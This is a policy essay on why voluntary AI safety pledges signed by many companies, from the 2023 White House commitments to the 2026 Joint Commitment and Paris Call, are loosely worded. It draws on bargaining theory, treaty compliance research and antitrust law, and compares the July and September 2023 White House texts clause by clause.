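# Why voluntary AI pledges signed by many companies are loosely worded

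## The pledges, who signed them, and what counts as loose wording

A joint AI safety pledge is a public statement in which several AI companies, usually at a government's invitation, promise steps to limit the harm their systems could do. The promises usually include testing models before release, protecting the model weights (the numbers learned in training that effectively make up the model) and telling the public something about the risks. No court enforces them. Since July 2023, governments have brought four sizeable groups of companies together to make such pledges, and critics have objected to the wording. A promise of "robust" controls, for example, has some content, but an outsider will struggle to tell when a company has broken it.

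The usual explanation for the loose wording is that many companies have to agree on the text. A pledge must therefore either require no more than the least willing company will accept or use words that each company can interpret in its own way. This explanation may well be right, but several others fit the same wording.

### The four pledges

| Pledge | Date | Sponsor | Companies | Legal status |
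|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary AI Commitments | 21 July 2023, with additions on 12 September 2023 and 26 July 2024 | White House (Biden) | 7, then 15, then 16 | Voluntary; companies intend them to last until regulation covers the same issues |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | 21 May 2024, with additions on 7 February 2025 | UK and South Korea | 16, then 20 | Voluntary |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | 29 September 2026 | White House (Trump) | 6 | Voluntary; "morally binding", in Trump's phrase |
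| Paris Call | 9 November 2026 | France | 9, alongside 9 governments | Diplomatic statement without penalties |

The first seven companies to sign in 2023 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the official fact sheet in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The next eight were a more mixed group: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple signed ten months later, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). In the July 2023 version of the text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), officials described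 it as "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

At Seoul, the companies made more specific pledges. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), each agreed to publish a safety framework, meaning its own policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models, before the next summit in France. Each also agreed that "in the extreme" it would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below certain thresholds. The first sixteen signatories included Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Nvidia, Magic AI, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025).

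The Joint Commitment fits on one page, and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of it. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) promise "four layers of controls and audits": internal controls that monitor each model, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The signatories add that it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time". Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced an enforcement mechanism.

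The September text also contained no dates. In December, the same six companies agreed to deadlines, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Under the pledges, which remain voluntary, they are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027.

The Paris Call is also known as the Paris Declaration, and sources count its signatories differently. The full text, in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine governments and nine companies, while The Next Web reported six countries and ten companies that November. The table follows the Dutch list because it names every signatory and comes from a government that signed. A fifth text, the Dumfries House Principles, appeared in early December 2026, after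 King Charles III invited AI developers to a meeting in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with British-American relations, drafted the ten principles. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, wrote that it was unclear how binding they were.

### Precision, depth and breadth

Complaints about "weak" pledges mix up three properties that can move separately.

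A pledge's precision is how well an outsider can tell from its text whether a given act fulfils it. Its depth is how much it requires beyond what a signatory would have done anyway, and its breadth is how many of the relevant companies sign it.

A hypothetical pledge might say, "Within 30 days of releasing a new model, each signatory will publish a list of the safety tests it ran." This clause is precise because anyone can check whether a company complied. But if every signatory already publishes such a list on launch day, the clause has no depth, because the companies can sign it without changing anything. Replacing "within 30 days" with "promptly" would make the clause less precise but no deeper. Keeping the 30 days and adding "and will release no model that has failed an outside laboratory's test" would make it much deeper and only slightly less precise. The number of signatories is separate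 from both precision and depth, since three companies or thirty could sign any of these versions.

Depth is the hardest of the three to measure, because it depends on what each company would have done without the pledge. Some of the companies that promised a safety framework at Seoul already had one. Several AI companies had begun publishing such policies in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), therefore added the words "where they have not done so already" to the duty to publish. In the same document, OpenAI's representative said the company had adopted its framework the year before. The Joint Commitment raises the same doubt, because the six companies had already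 put several of its practices in place, according to Deutscher's *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (2026).

A pledge can be precise about only the easy part of what it promises. The Joint Commitment has December deadlines, so anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But there is no deadline for the auditor to finish, as Stan pointed out, and the companies only "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee by the end of January. There is a firm deadline for setting standards, but the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) that nobody had yet fully defined the "critical areas" that the internal controls must monitor.

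How broad a pledge is depends on which companies count as relevant, which is a matter of judgement. Adobe matters a good deal to a promise about labelling AI-made images but rather little to one about models that escape human control. A raw count of signatories can therefore mislead. The six companies that signed at the White House in 2026 may cover more of the frontier (the most capable general-purpose models) than some longer lists, although they don't include Microsoft, Amazon or any company from outside the United States. The Paris list doesn't include Google, Meta, xAI or Nvidia. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have signed all four pledges.

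### Four kinds of loose wording

Loose wording lowers precision, but it does so in different ways:

- Vague terms have no agreed boundary. Example: the July 2023 White House text has companies keep unreleased weights in an "appropriately secure environment".
- Ambiguous terms have two rival readings, each fairly clear in itself. Example: the 2023 fact sheet has companies agree that weights should go out only "when security risks are considered", which can mean that the company thought about the risks or that it found them acceptable.
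- Qualifiers leave the signatory to judge when a duty applies. Example: at Seoul the companies promised to assess risks before and during training "as appropriate".
- Some matters the text leaves wholly to each signatory. Example: each company at Seoul sets its own thresholds for intolerable risk.

With a vague term, an outsider can still judge the extreme cases. A company that left its unreleased weights on an open web server would not have kept them "appropriately secure" by anyone's standard. Ambiguity is worse in one respect, because a company can clearly comply on one reading and clearly be in breach on the other. The ambiguity in the fact sheet's phrase about security risks matters commercially. Meta gives away the weights of some of its models, and a company that does so after an internal discussion has "considered" the risks in the first sense. A rival that keeps its weights secret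 could sign the same sentence in the second sense and believe it had agreed to something much stricter. The phrase alone cannot establish whether anyone chose it so that both kinds of company could sign.

A qualifier can make an otherwise exact duty loose. "Test every model for biological risk before training ends, as appropriate" specifies what to test, what to test for and by when, but a company that ran no tests could still say that none were appropriate.

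A pledge that leaves a matter to each signatory can still lead to precise commitments. The Seoul text states that it should be possible to assess whether a company has crossed its thresholds, so a company that takes this seriously will put a checkable limit in its own document. A limit that a company defines for itself under a common pledge is a self-set threshold, and twenty companies may set twenty different ones. A pledge that omits a detail also leaves it to each company, but is less likely to produce anything checkable. Fortune (2023) noted that some of the first White House commitments called for third-party oversight without specifying who would do the auditing or hold the companies accountable.

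### A low floor and a hidden disagreement

Two bargains can produce a pledge that looks weak. Suppose ten companies are negotiating a pledge on outside testing. Nine would let an independent laboratory test every model before release. The tenth would agree only to publish a summary of its own tests.

The companies could agree that each will publish a summary of its own tests within 30 days of release. This is lowest-common-denominator drafting, in which the parties settle on terms the least willing of them will accept because all must agree. The resulting pledge is shallow, at least for the nine, but its meaning is clear to everyone.

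Or they could agree that each company will submit its models to "meaningful independent scrutiny". The nine take this to mean scrutiny by the laboratory, while the tenth takes it to mean scrutiny by a committee of its own board with a couple of outside directors. This is constructive ambiguity, which means deliberately choosing wording that parties who disagree can each read in their own favour, so that they can all sign. The clause sounds more demanding than the summary clause, but it may require even less of the tenth company.

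Asking each signatory separately what the clause obliges it to do could show whether the clause sets a low minimum or hides a disagreement. The answers would be modest and alike if the minimum is low, and would differ if there is a disagreement.

Critics often confuse limited agreement with ambiguous wording, and the shorthand of news coverage encourages this. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the Joint Commitment as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" and called the pact "deliberately light-touch". That is a fair summary of the mood, but "police yourselves" could describe either companies that agreed on very little or companies that agreed on wording while privately disagreeing about what an audit is.

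The remedy for a loosely worded pledge depends on why it is loose. If the companies could agree only on a weak commitment, better drafting will just make the weakness easier to see. Strengthening the commitment takes pressure on the reluctant company, a smaller group that goes ahead without it, or a law. If the wording hides a disagreement, the remedy is to settle the meaning by defining the term, naming someone to interpret it, or having each company publish its own reading. A company may withdraw once the meaning is settled, however. A campaign for "stronger" language in an ambiguous clause may only produce a grander adjective. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, called instead for legal liability and regulation, which would apply to the companies however loosely they had worded their pledge.

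### Rival explanations

One of four explanations worth testing is that reluctant companies dilute the text. If so, a pledge should get weaker as more reluctant companies join, and it should commit companies to less than the keenest signatories have already promised on their own. The 2023 text is at least consistent with this, since it allows individual companies to make additional commitments.

Alternatively, the sponsor may draft the pledge to attract signatures from the start. In the British announcement of the Seoul pledge, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, praised the fact that "so many leading AI companies from so many different parts of the globe" had agreed. Trump likewise told reporters in 2026 that there was "a lot of commonality" among the companies, according to Basu. Such a sponsor might write a loose first draft before any company had objected. The final text would look the same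 as one produced by hard negotiation, so readers could learn which had happened only from drafts and participants' accounts.

The wording may also be loose because nobody knew enough to be exact. The White House text of July 2023 describes testing as "an open area of scientific inquiry", and the Seoul text refers to "the evolving state of the science". If this explanation is right, a company writing its own pledge alone should be just as loose on the same points, and the wording should tighten as measurement improves. The explanation is strong for vague thresholds of catastrophic risk but very weak for a missing deadline or an unnamed auditor, since neither depends on science.

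Some flexible wording may simply reflect the signatories' different businesses. A chip designer, a maker of office software and a developer of frontier models cannot sensibly carry identical duties. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the September version, recognises in its preamble that "different AI actors have different responsibilities depending on their roles". If this is the main cause, the flexible passages should be the ones covering duties that differ by role, and a pledge among near-identical companies should be tightly worded.

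These explanations overlap. A company may be reluctant because its business is different, and it may cite scientific uncertainty because that sounds better than reluctance. The Joint Commitment is hard to explain by the number of signers alone. It had only six companies, the fewest of the four pledges, yet the version they first signed, in September, had no deadlines. About two months later the same six accepted several, so a refusal to accept any deadlines can't be why the first version had none. It may have been written in haste, or its sponsor may have been content to ask for little.

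## Bargaining theory: why agreement among many firms weakens or blurs a text

The political scientist Arild Underdal set out what scholars now call the "law of the least ambitious program" in a 1980 book on fisheries in the North-East Atlantic. The law holds that when states can manage a problem only if all the significant parties agree, and they judge the proposed rules "only on [their] own merits", they will adopt no more than is "acceptable to the least enthusiastic party".

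The law holds only under several conditions, which Hovi and Sprinz (2006) set out in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*. Every party must consent, and each must care only about its own payoff. Nobody may buy a party's consent with money or a favour on another issue (a side payment). Underdal accepted that side payments, arguments and political pressure sometimes move a reluctant party. In the 1980s, for example, Britain resisted a European directive on pollution from large power plants. The other members compensated Britain's allies until Britain stood alone and gave way. A government that convenes AI companies can also offer public contracts or threaten a stricter law.

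AI pledges meet the consent condition in one sense, since a company that dislikes the text can refuse to sign and carry on under its own policy. But its refusal may not stop the others from going ahead. Underdal added in 1998 that only "pivotal" parties hold a veto in practice, and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change came into force without the United States. The White House could probably have announced its 2023 pledge without Inflection, but it could hardly have done so without OpenAI. *Strategic Barriers to Dispute Resolution* (2003) describes a formal version of this, the "sufficient consensus" rule that negotiators used in South Africa and Northern Ireland to keep a single holdout from blocking a settlement.

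The law also fits a first agreement better than an amendment. Hovi and Sprinz point out that once a text exists and changing it requires unanimity, the party that wants the strongest terms can block any attempt to weaken it. This protects a voluntary pledge less than a treaty, because a company can simply leave.

### The arithmetic of the least willing firm

A simple model shows how fast a precise text weakens as more firms have to agree to it. Suppose each of n firms has a limit, the strictest text it would sign, on a scale from 0 (no duties) to 1 (the strictest text anyone has proposed). Suppose also that the limits are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. A precise text that all the firms will sign can be no stricter than the lowest limit. The chance that every limit is above x is (1 − x)ⁿ, and integrating this from 0 to 1 gives an expected lowest limit of 1/(n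 + 1), which is 0.125 for 7 firms and 0.059 for 16.

Suppose the drafters want a text that allows every firm's preferred reading, and that these readings fall on the scale in the same random way. The wording must cover the range from the lowest reading to the highest. For n firms, the expected lowest reading is 1/(n + 1) and the expected highest is n/(n + 1), so the expected spread is (n − 1)/(n + 1), or 0.75 for 7 firms and 0.88 for 16.

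| Firms | Pledge of that size | Expected minimum | Expected spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Joint Commitment | 0.143 | 0.714 |
| 7 | White House, July 2023 | 0.125 | 0.750 |
| 9 | Paris Call | 0.100 | 0.800 |
| 16 | Seoul, May 2024 | 0.059 | 0.882 |
| 20 | Seoul, February 2025 | 0.048 | 0.905 |

Most of the weakening comes from the first few firms added. One firm writing alone has an expected limit of 0.5, and with three firms the expected minimum is already down to 0.25. Going from 7 firms to 16 more than halves the minimum, but the drop is only from 0.125 to about 0.06. The expected second-lowest limit is 2/(n + 1), so leaving out the least willing firm doubles the expected minimum. In a group of 16, that raises it almost as much as cutting the group to 7 at random.

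The two formulas suggest why a sponsor might prefer blurred wording. With 16 firms, the sponsor can announce a clear standard that requires almost nothing, or a vague phrase that the keenest firm reads as very demanding. The least willing firm gives up nothing by signing the vague phrase. The keenest firm has a reason to object, because it may take on the burden of its strict reading while a rival ignores that reading. Bargaining alone therefore doesn't explain a blurred text, since the keen firms must also have accepted the wording, perhaps because they wanted the rival's signature or never expected anyone to hold them to the strict reading.

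Among other simplifications, the model treats firms' limits as independent, but real firms compete for the same customers and hire from the same pool of researchers. If all their limits were identical, adding firms would not weaken the text. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan for regulating AI. They agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but split on the US government's role. A joint text from the three would probably be fairly clear about testing and vague about government. The Joint Commitment roughly fits this, with its outside auditor and its remark that legislation may make sense "over time", although three other companies also had to accept it.

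Sponsors tend to invite firms that are likely to agree rather than choosing at random, which raises the level of commitment that all the firms will accept. A pledge also has many clauses, so a company that strongly objects to one may accept it in exchange for a lighter duty elsewhere.

The most serious omission is that a firm's limit may depend on who else signs. A company might refuse to delay its releases alone but accept a delay that bound all its rivals, so a broader pledge could be stricter. Anthropic has said something close to this. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the company as expecting that it would slow or pause development if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". But a company can't verify that its rivals are keeping a promise if it can't tell what the promise requires, so vague wording removes the one way more signatures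 might make the text stricter.

### Five firms, one step each

Suppose five firms test their models at levels 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 on a scale of thoroughness, and each would agree to test one level higher than it does now. A sponsor proposes a precise minimum level and lets each firm decide whether to sign.

| Minimum level | Firms that sign | Firm that changes its practice | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
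| 2 | 5 | The one at level 1 | 1 step |
| 4 | 4 | The one at level 3 | 1 step |
| 6 | 3 | The one at level 5 | 1 step |
| 8 | 2 | The one at level 7 | 1 step |
| 10 | 1 | The one at level 9 | 1 step |

Whatever minimum the pledge sets, it gets at most one firm to do more than it already does, and only by one step. Firms below that one refuse to sign, and firms above it already meet the minimum. Raising the minimum makes the pledge look tougher but only reduces the number of signatures.

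A rule that requires each firm to go one step above its own current practice moves all five, for a total of five steps. The rule is precise if each firm's starting level is on record. All five would also sign a vague text, such as "each firm will strengthen its testing as appropriate". The result could then be anything from no change to five steps, depending on what the firms choose to do, and an outsider couldn't tell from the text which firms had kept their word.

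A good compliance record can mislead. Suppose all five firms sign up to level 2 and the firm at level 1 breaks its promise. Compliance is 80%, but no firm's testing has improved. If two firms break their promises under the one-step rule, compliance is only 60%, but testing has improved by three steps in total.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this point about treaties in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* They were responding to scholars who had found that states usually comply with their agreements under little threat of punishment, and concluded that punishment matters less than people think. Downs and colleagues compared this to judging school orchestras by counting mistakes. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may still make few mistakes because it has switched to easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to write and tend to avoid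 those they would break, so judging a treaty requires looking at its depth as well as its compliance rate.

Their examples include SALT II, a US-Soviet arms control treaty that allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50–70%. In a plan to protect the Mediterranean, governments reached consensus by removing every meaningful limit on dumping, and pollution got worse.

Downs and colleagues also argued that deeper agreements need stronger penalties, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In their model of two states with tariffs of 100%, a treaty to cut tariffs by 5% holds if each side can punish cheating for two periods. Even the threat of permanent punishment can support a cut of only about 37%. A pledge with no penalties should therefore be either shallow or often broken. Vague wording lets companies avoid this choice, since a vague pledge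 can sound deep without anyone being able to show that a company broke it.

Precise wording doesn't replace penalties, though. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. Part of the gain came from easier checking, since an inspector can see a tank much more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean. But Downs and colleagues stress that port authorities could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator some $20,000 a day. The Joint Commitment's date for hiring an auditor is as easy to check as a ballast tank, but no one can stop a company from operating because it missed that date.

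### Different duties for different firms

If precise common terms suit only some members, a sponsor may have to choose between a small, demanding group and a large, undemanding one. Downs and colleagues wrote that they did not know whether this trade-off was real. They later argued that agreements that start with few members tend to become deeper.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, traced the trade-off to the models' assumption that all members must set their policy at the same level. If eleven states vote on one pollution limit, the state in the middle decides, and admitting less enthusiastic states moves the middle towards a laxer limit. But many treaties set a different limit for each member. The other members then don't need to relax their limits when a reluctant state joins, because that state wants to keep its own pollution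 high but doesn't want its neighbours to pollute more.

Gilligan gives a numerical example in which four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution if left alone and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. In a treaty among all five, the fifth state cuts its pollution only to 1.34 units. The state that proposed the treaty cuts to 0.51 and the other three to 0.11 each, so total pollution is about 2.2. If the four leave the fifth state out, it stays at 2 and total pollution is about 3.5. The four also pollute more themselves in the smaller treaty, because they no longer get the fifth state's cut in return for their own.

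This is the logic of the one-step rule, and it is the strongest theoretical reason to doubt that many signatures require weak or vague wording. But it has limits that matter for AI pledges. Some promises work only if everyone makes the same one. Gilligan mentions Europe's single currency, and a shared scale for rating the severity of AI incidents would be similar. Gilligan's treaty also takes effect only if every invited state accepts it. The fifth state would be better off outside, benefiting from its neighbours' cuts without making its own, but it signs because its refusal would stop the treaty from taking effect. A reluctant AI company usually has no such reason to sign, since its rivals can go ahead without it. Members in the model also punish cheating by returning to their old behaviour for a while, and no joint AI pledge contains such a threat.

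Differentiated duties also take work to negotiate. In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, Thompson and Verdier describe a tradeoff between wasting incentives by offering the same terms to states with different costs of complying and wasting effort by negotiating many tailored agreements. A sponsor using the one-step rule would have to establish each company's current practice, and the companies might not cooperate. In climate talks, according to Harstad's *On International Cooperation* (2024), countries that have already invested in clean energy end up with tighter limits, and because countries expect this, they invest less before the talks. An AI company that expected its current practice to become its baseline could likewise put off a new safety test until after the signing.

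A sponsor can avoid this work by letting each company define its own duty, as the Seoul text does with thresholds. But a company that sets its own duty may choose a very light one. Gilligan's result depends on members bargaining over each other's duties, not just setting their own.

### When a broad, shallow agreement is better

A shallow agreement may still be worth having if it brings in enough parties. In *Consensus Treaties*, Barrett (2002) showed that countries supplying a shared benefit often do better with a treaty they all join, even though getting everyone to join means asking less of each. Barrett also disagreed with Downs and colleagues about the main obstacle to cooperation, arguing in a 1998 paper that it is the difficulty of deterring countries from staying outside, and that making members comply is a lesser problem.

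Harstad has a simple model of when the enthusiasts should accept shallow terms. Suppose, for illustration, that three keen firms would each make a safety effort of 2, while several reluctant firms would each make an effort of only 0.5. Each firm gains 1 for every unit of effort by another firm and loses x²/2 from its own effort of x. If the keen firms go ahead alone, each gains 4 and loses 2, for a net benefit of 2. If they drop to 0.5 and two reluctant firms join, each nets 1.875, slightly less than by going ahead alone. If three reluctant firms join, each nets 2.375, so the shallow agreement is better for the keen firms. They would do better still, at 3.5 each, if they kept their effort at 2 while the three reluctant firms contributed 0.5 each. Harstad notes that giving firms different duties can be the better design, which agrees with Gilligan.

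Asking for less can also keep more parties in an agreement. In another of Harstad's models, members who fully count one another's gains set themselves demanding duties, and no more than three parties will stay in. If they give the other members' gains half as much weight, up to five will stay. Each of the five does as much as each of the three did, because a larger group gains more from each member's effort. Asking for less stops helping once no relevant parties remain to recruit, or if the important ones would have joined anyway.

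That is a serious limit for frontier AI, where perhaps a dozen companies matter. The industry has no equivalent of the 150-odd countries that signed the Paris Agreement on climate change but had no binding targets under Kyoto. Climate models also add up everyone's efforts, so a little from many countries can outweigh a lot from a few. Some AI harms, such as a flood of fake images, may work like this. But if one careless company could cause a catastrophe by releasing a single model, a weak duty on all companies might barely reduce the risk. It would then be worth conceding a lot to get that company to accept a strong duty, but very little to get it to sign a weak one.

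Barrett's defence of consensus is qualified. After governments adopted the Paris Agreement, Barrett (2015), in *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start*, asked whether they had managed to agree only because the text "asks countries to do very little". Barrett's argument supports shallow terms, but these can be precise and need not let each signatory read them in its own way. Harstad quotes critics of the Paris Agreement who were concerned about vague wording as well as modest ambition, fearing that governments would use the vagueness to limit what they did.

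### Pressures particular to AI pledges

Summit deadlines and competition law may also loosen a pledge's wording. The table sets their predictions beside those of the four explanations introduced earlier.

| Possible cause | What one should see if it is the main cause |
|---|---|
| A reluctant company | The text weakens when that company joins and tightens when it leaves |
| A summit deadline | The same companies tighten the text soon after the ceremony |
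| A sponsor who counts signatures | The first draft is already loose, before any company has objected |
| Unlike business models | The looseness disappears once the text assigns duties by role |
| Immature measurement | A company's own policy is loose on the same points, and firms up as tests improve |
| Competition law | Joint limits on developing or releasing models are loose, while other duties are precise |

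The Joint Commitment gives the deadline explanation some support, since its six signatories added dates about two months after the White House event. Seoul fits the explanation less well, because the companies there also faced a summit deadline and still accepted a due date for their safety frameworks. A series of summits can therefore make a text more precise by providing due dates. Haste most plausibly explains missing details that nobody opposed.

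Theory suggests that a determined sponsor could often get more than the least ambitious text. Hovi and Sprinz imagine two parties who would both accept either a strict reform or a mild one rather than nothing. If the strict reform comes up first, the reluctant party vetoes it, knowing that the mild one will follow. If the mild reform comes up first, the keen party vetoes it, and the reluctant party then has to accept the strict one. A government that controls the order of proposals, or that can make a final offer, has a similar advantage. It loses this advantage if it needs the ceremony more than the companies do, since a company that knows the president has already invited the press can hold out for softer words.

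Different business models are a good reason to give companies different duties, but drafters could do that with a separate clause for each kind of company rather than vague wording. It is more likely that companies' differences make a tailored text slow to negotiate, so drafters settle for a vague phrase. If so, loose wording should appear mostly where the group is mixed and the sponsor is short of time, which makes the effect of these differences hard to separate from that of the deadline.

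Measurement is a difficulty for any limit on model capabilities. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete doubles roughly every four months, or eightfold in a year. A numerical limit that looked sensible at one summit could therefore look absurd at the next. This is a reason to set a number with a revision date. Leaving the number out is justified only where nobody yet knows what to measure.

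### Competition law

Competing companies also have a legal reason to avoid exact joint promises. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, but they ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output without hearing any justification. Felstead argues that a joint pause in AI development could be treated the same way as an agreement to limit output, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

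Safety might not work as a defence even under the rule of reason. When an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger public safety, the Supreme Court called the argument "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy. A company that wrongly assumes its agreement is legal faces triple damages and years of lawsuits, including some by state attorneys general, who need not follow a lenient federal policy.

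The legal risk rises as an agreement becomes more precise. Felstead considers several versions of a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and other developers pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each company signs a separate contract with a shared auditor who triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend but still resembles a joint restraint. A formal agreement between the companies is the riskiest version. The features that would make it work, including "commitment, notification obligations, verification, and consequences for defection", would also help a plaintiff prove that an unlawful agreement existed. A lawyer reviewing a draft pledge would therefore have good reason to replace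 "all signatories will pause" with "each signatory will consider pausing".

Evidence suggests that such worries affect what companies do. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that antitrust concerns had made members cautious about even discussing how to detect distillation, in which a rival trains a model on their models' outputs, and that they had not discussed how to counter it at all. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports this testimony and adds that the American competition agencies made matters worse in late 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies have since asked for comments on new guidelines by 24 April 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). In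 March 2026, Felstead suggested in Lawfare that such guidance could promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

Much of this evidence comes from people who want the law changed. Meserole speaks for the companies, and Just Security's contributors disclose that they developed a legislative proposal on the subject. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) rejects the companies' call for an exemption as "a ruse". Contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) disagree about whether existing law allows enough safety cooperation. The law doesn't stop all such cooperation. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks before one of its executives revealed this in September 2026.

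Competition law explains rather little of the pledges' wording. Hiring an auditor or publishing a safety framework doesn't limit any company's output, so lawyers' fears about output limits cannot explain why dates are missing from the September version of the Joint Commitment. Those fears are a better explanation for Seoul's self-set thresholds, but one would also expect self-set thresholds if the companies disagreed about the right threshold or if none of them knew how to measure it.

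A bill now before Congress could help distinguish between these possibilities. Four members from both parties introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on 23 July 2026. It would protect companies that coordinate delays in developing or releasing AI to address listed security risks, if they notify the Justice Department first and can prove they acted in good faith. If the bill passes and the next joint pledge sets exact terms for a delay, the companies' lawyers were probably an obstacle to such terms before. If the bill passes and the companies still promise only to consider a delay, something else explains the loose wording.

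## Text comparison: the White House commitments before and after eight more firms joined

The White House published the first version of its commitments on 21 July 2023, for seven companies, and issued a second version when eight more joined on 12 September. The wording changed little, even though the group roughly doubled. Commitments 3 to 8 are identical in both versions, and so is most of 1 and 2. The law firm Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) described the new pledges as "mirroring" the old ones. The White House announced a "second round" without mentioning any change.

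The table lists the changes. Red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find out what harm it can do.

| Passage | July | September | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover page | Promises "binding obligations" later | No cover page | None on the duties |
| Subject | "AI technology" | "generative AI (foundation) model technology" | Slightly narrower |
| Preamble | Nothing on roles | Responsibilities differ by role "in the AI development lifecycle", and risk management by system | Looser |
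| Scope | Models beyond the "current industry frontier" | Models beyond the company's own most advanced one | Wider for companies behind the frontier |
| 1: why red-teaming is essential | No qualifier | "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations" | Little or none |
| 1: list of risks to test for | No qualifier | "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case" | Looser |
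| 2: what a forum for sharing information can do | No qualifier | The same phrase on privacy and contracts | Little or none |
| 3 to 8 | – | Identical | None in the wording, but the new scope changes when 3 to 6 apply |

### The new qualifiers

On a strict reading, the phrase about privacy and contracts does not release the companies from any duty, though it looks like an escape clause. In commitment 1, it qualifies the statement that the companies "understand that" robust red-teaming is essential. The promise to build a testing programme comes two sentences later, without the phrase. In commitment 2, the phrase qualifies what a forum "can facilitate", which is not a duty.

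The reference to laws was also redundant, because both preambles already describe the commitments as consistent with existing law. The phrase "contractual obligations" is new, and companies write their own contracts. A company that had promised its customers confidentiality could cite the phrase when declining to share something, even if the grammar didn't support that reading. Salesforce's *Tracking Our Progress on the White House Voluntary AI Commitments* (2024) describes the company and the other September signatories as "enterprise AI companies", meaning they sell to businesses. Such companies commonly sign confidentiality terms, so the phrase may have been added for them.

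"Where relevant" does more, because it qualifies a real duty. In July the companies promised to give "significant attention" to five areas of risk:

- biological, chemical and radiological weapons
- cyberattacks
- tool use and the control of physical systems
- self-replication
- societal harms such as bias

In September they promised this only where an area was relevant to the model, and the text leaves that judgement to the company.

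The July wording has no exception for image generators, but under the September wording a company could decide that weapons were irrelevant to an image generator and skip the test. OpenAI (2023) reported that it had red-teamed DALL-E 3 for its ability to produce pictures and diagrams that would help someone make or spread weapons of mass destruction. The testers found minimal risk, partly because the images were inaccurate, so skipping the test would apparently have done no harm in this case, though OpenAI knew that only because it had run the test.

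The qualifier is sensible for a narrow product but risky for a general one. Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, wrote in the Washington think tank's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that there was no straightforward way to identify all of a system's dangerous capabilities. If he is right, a company that chooses tests based on what it believes a model can do will tend to miss dangerous capabilities it didn't expect.

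### The change of scope

The scope clause applies only "where commitments mention particular models". Commitments 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 mention them and contain nearly all the concrete duties. Commitments 2, 7 and 8 apply regardless of which models a company makes.

The July text covered only models more powerful overall than anything on the market, such as GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan. Tim Fist of CNAS pointed out that this excluded every system no more capable than GPT-4, then the best general-purpose model. The threshold was high even for some of the first seven companies. A successor to Amazon's Titan, for example, would have been covered only if it also beat GPT-4.

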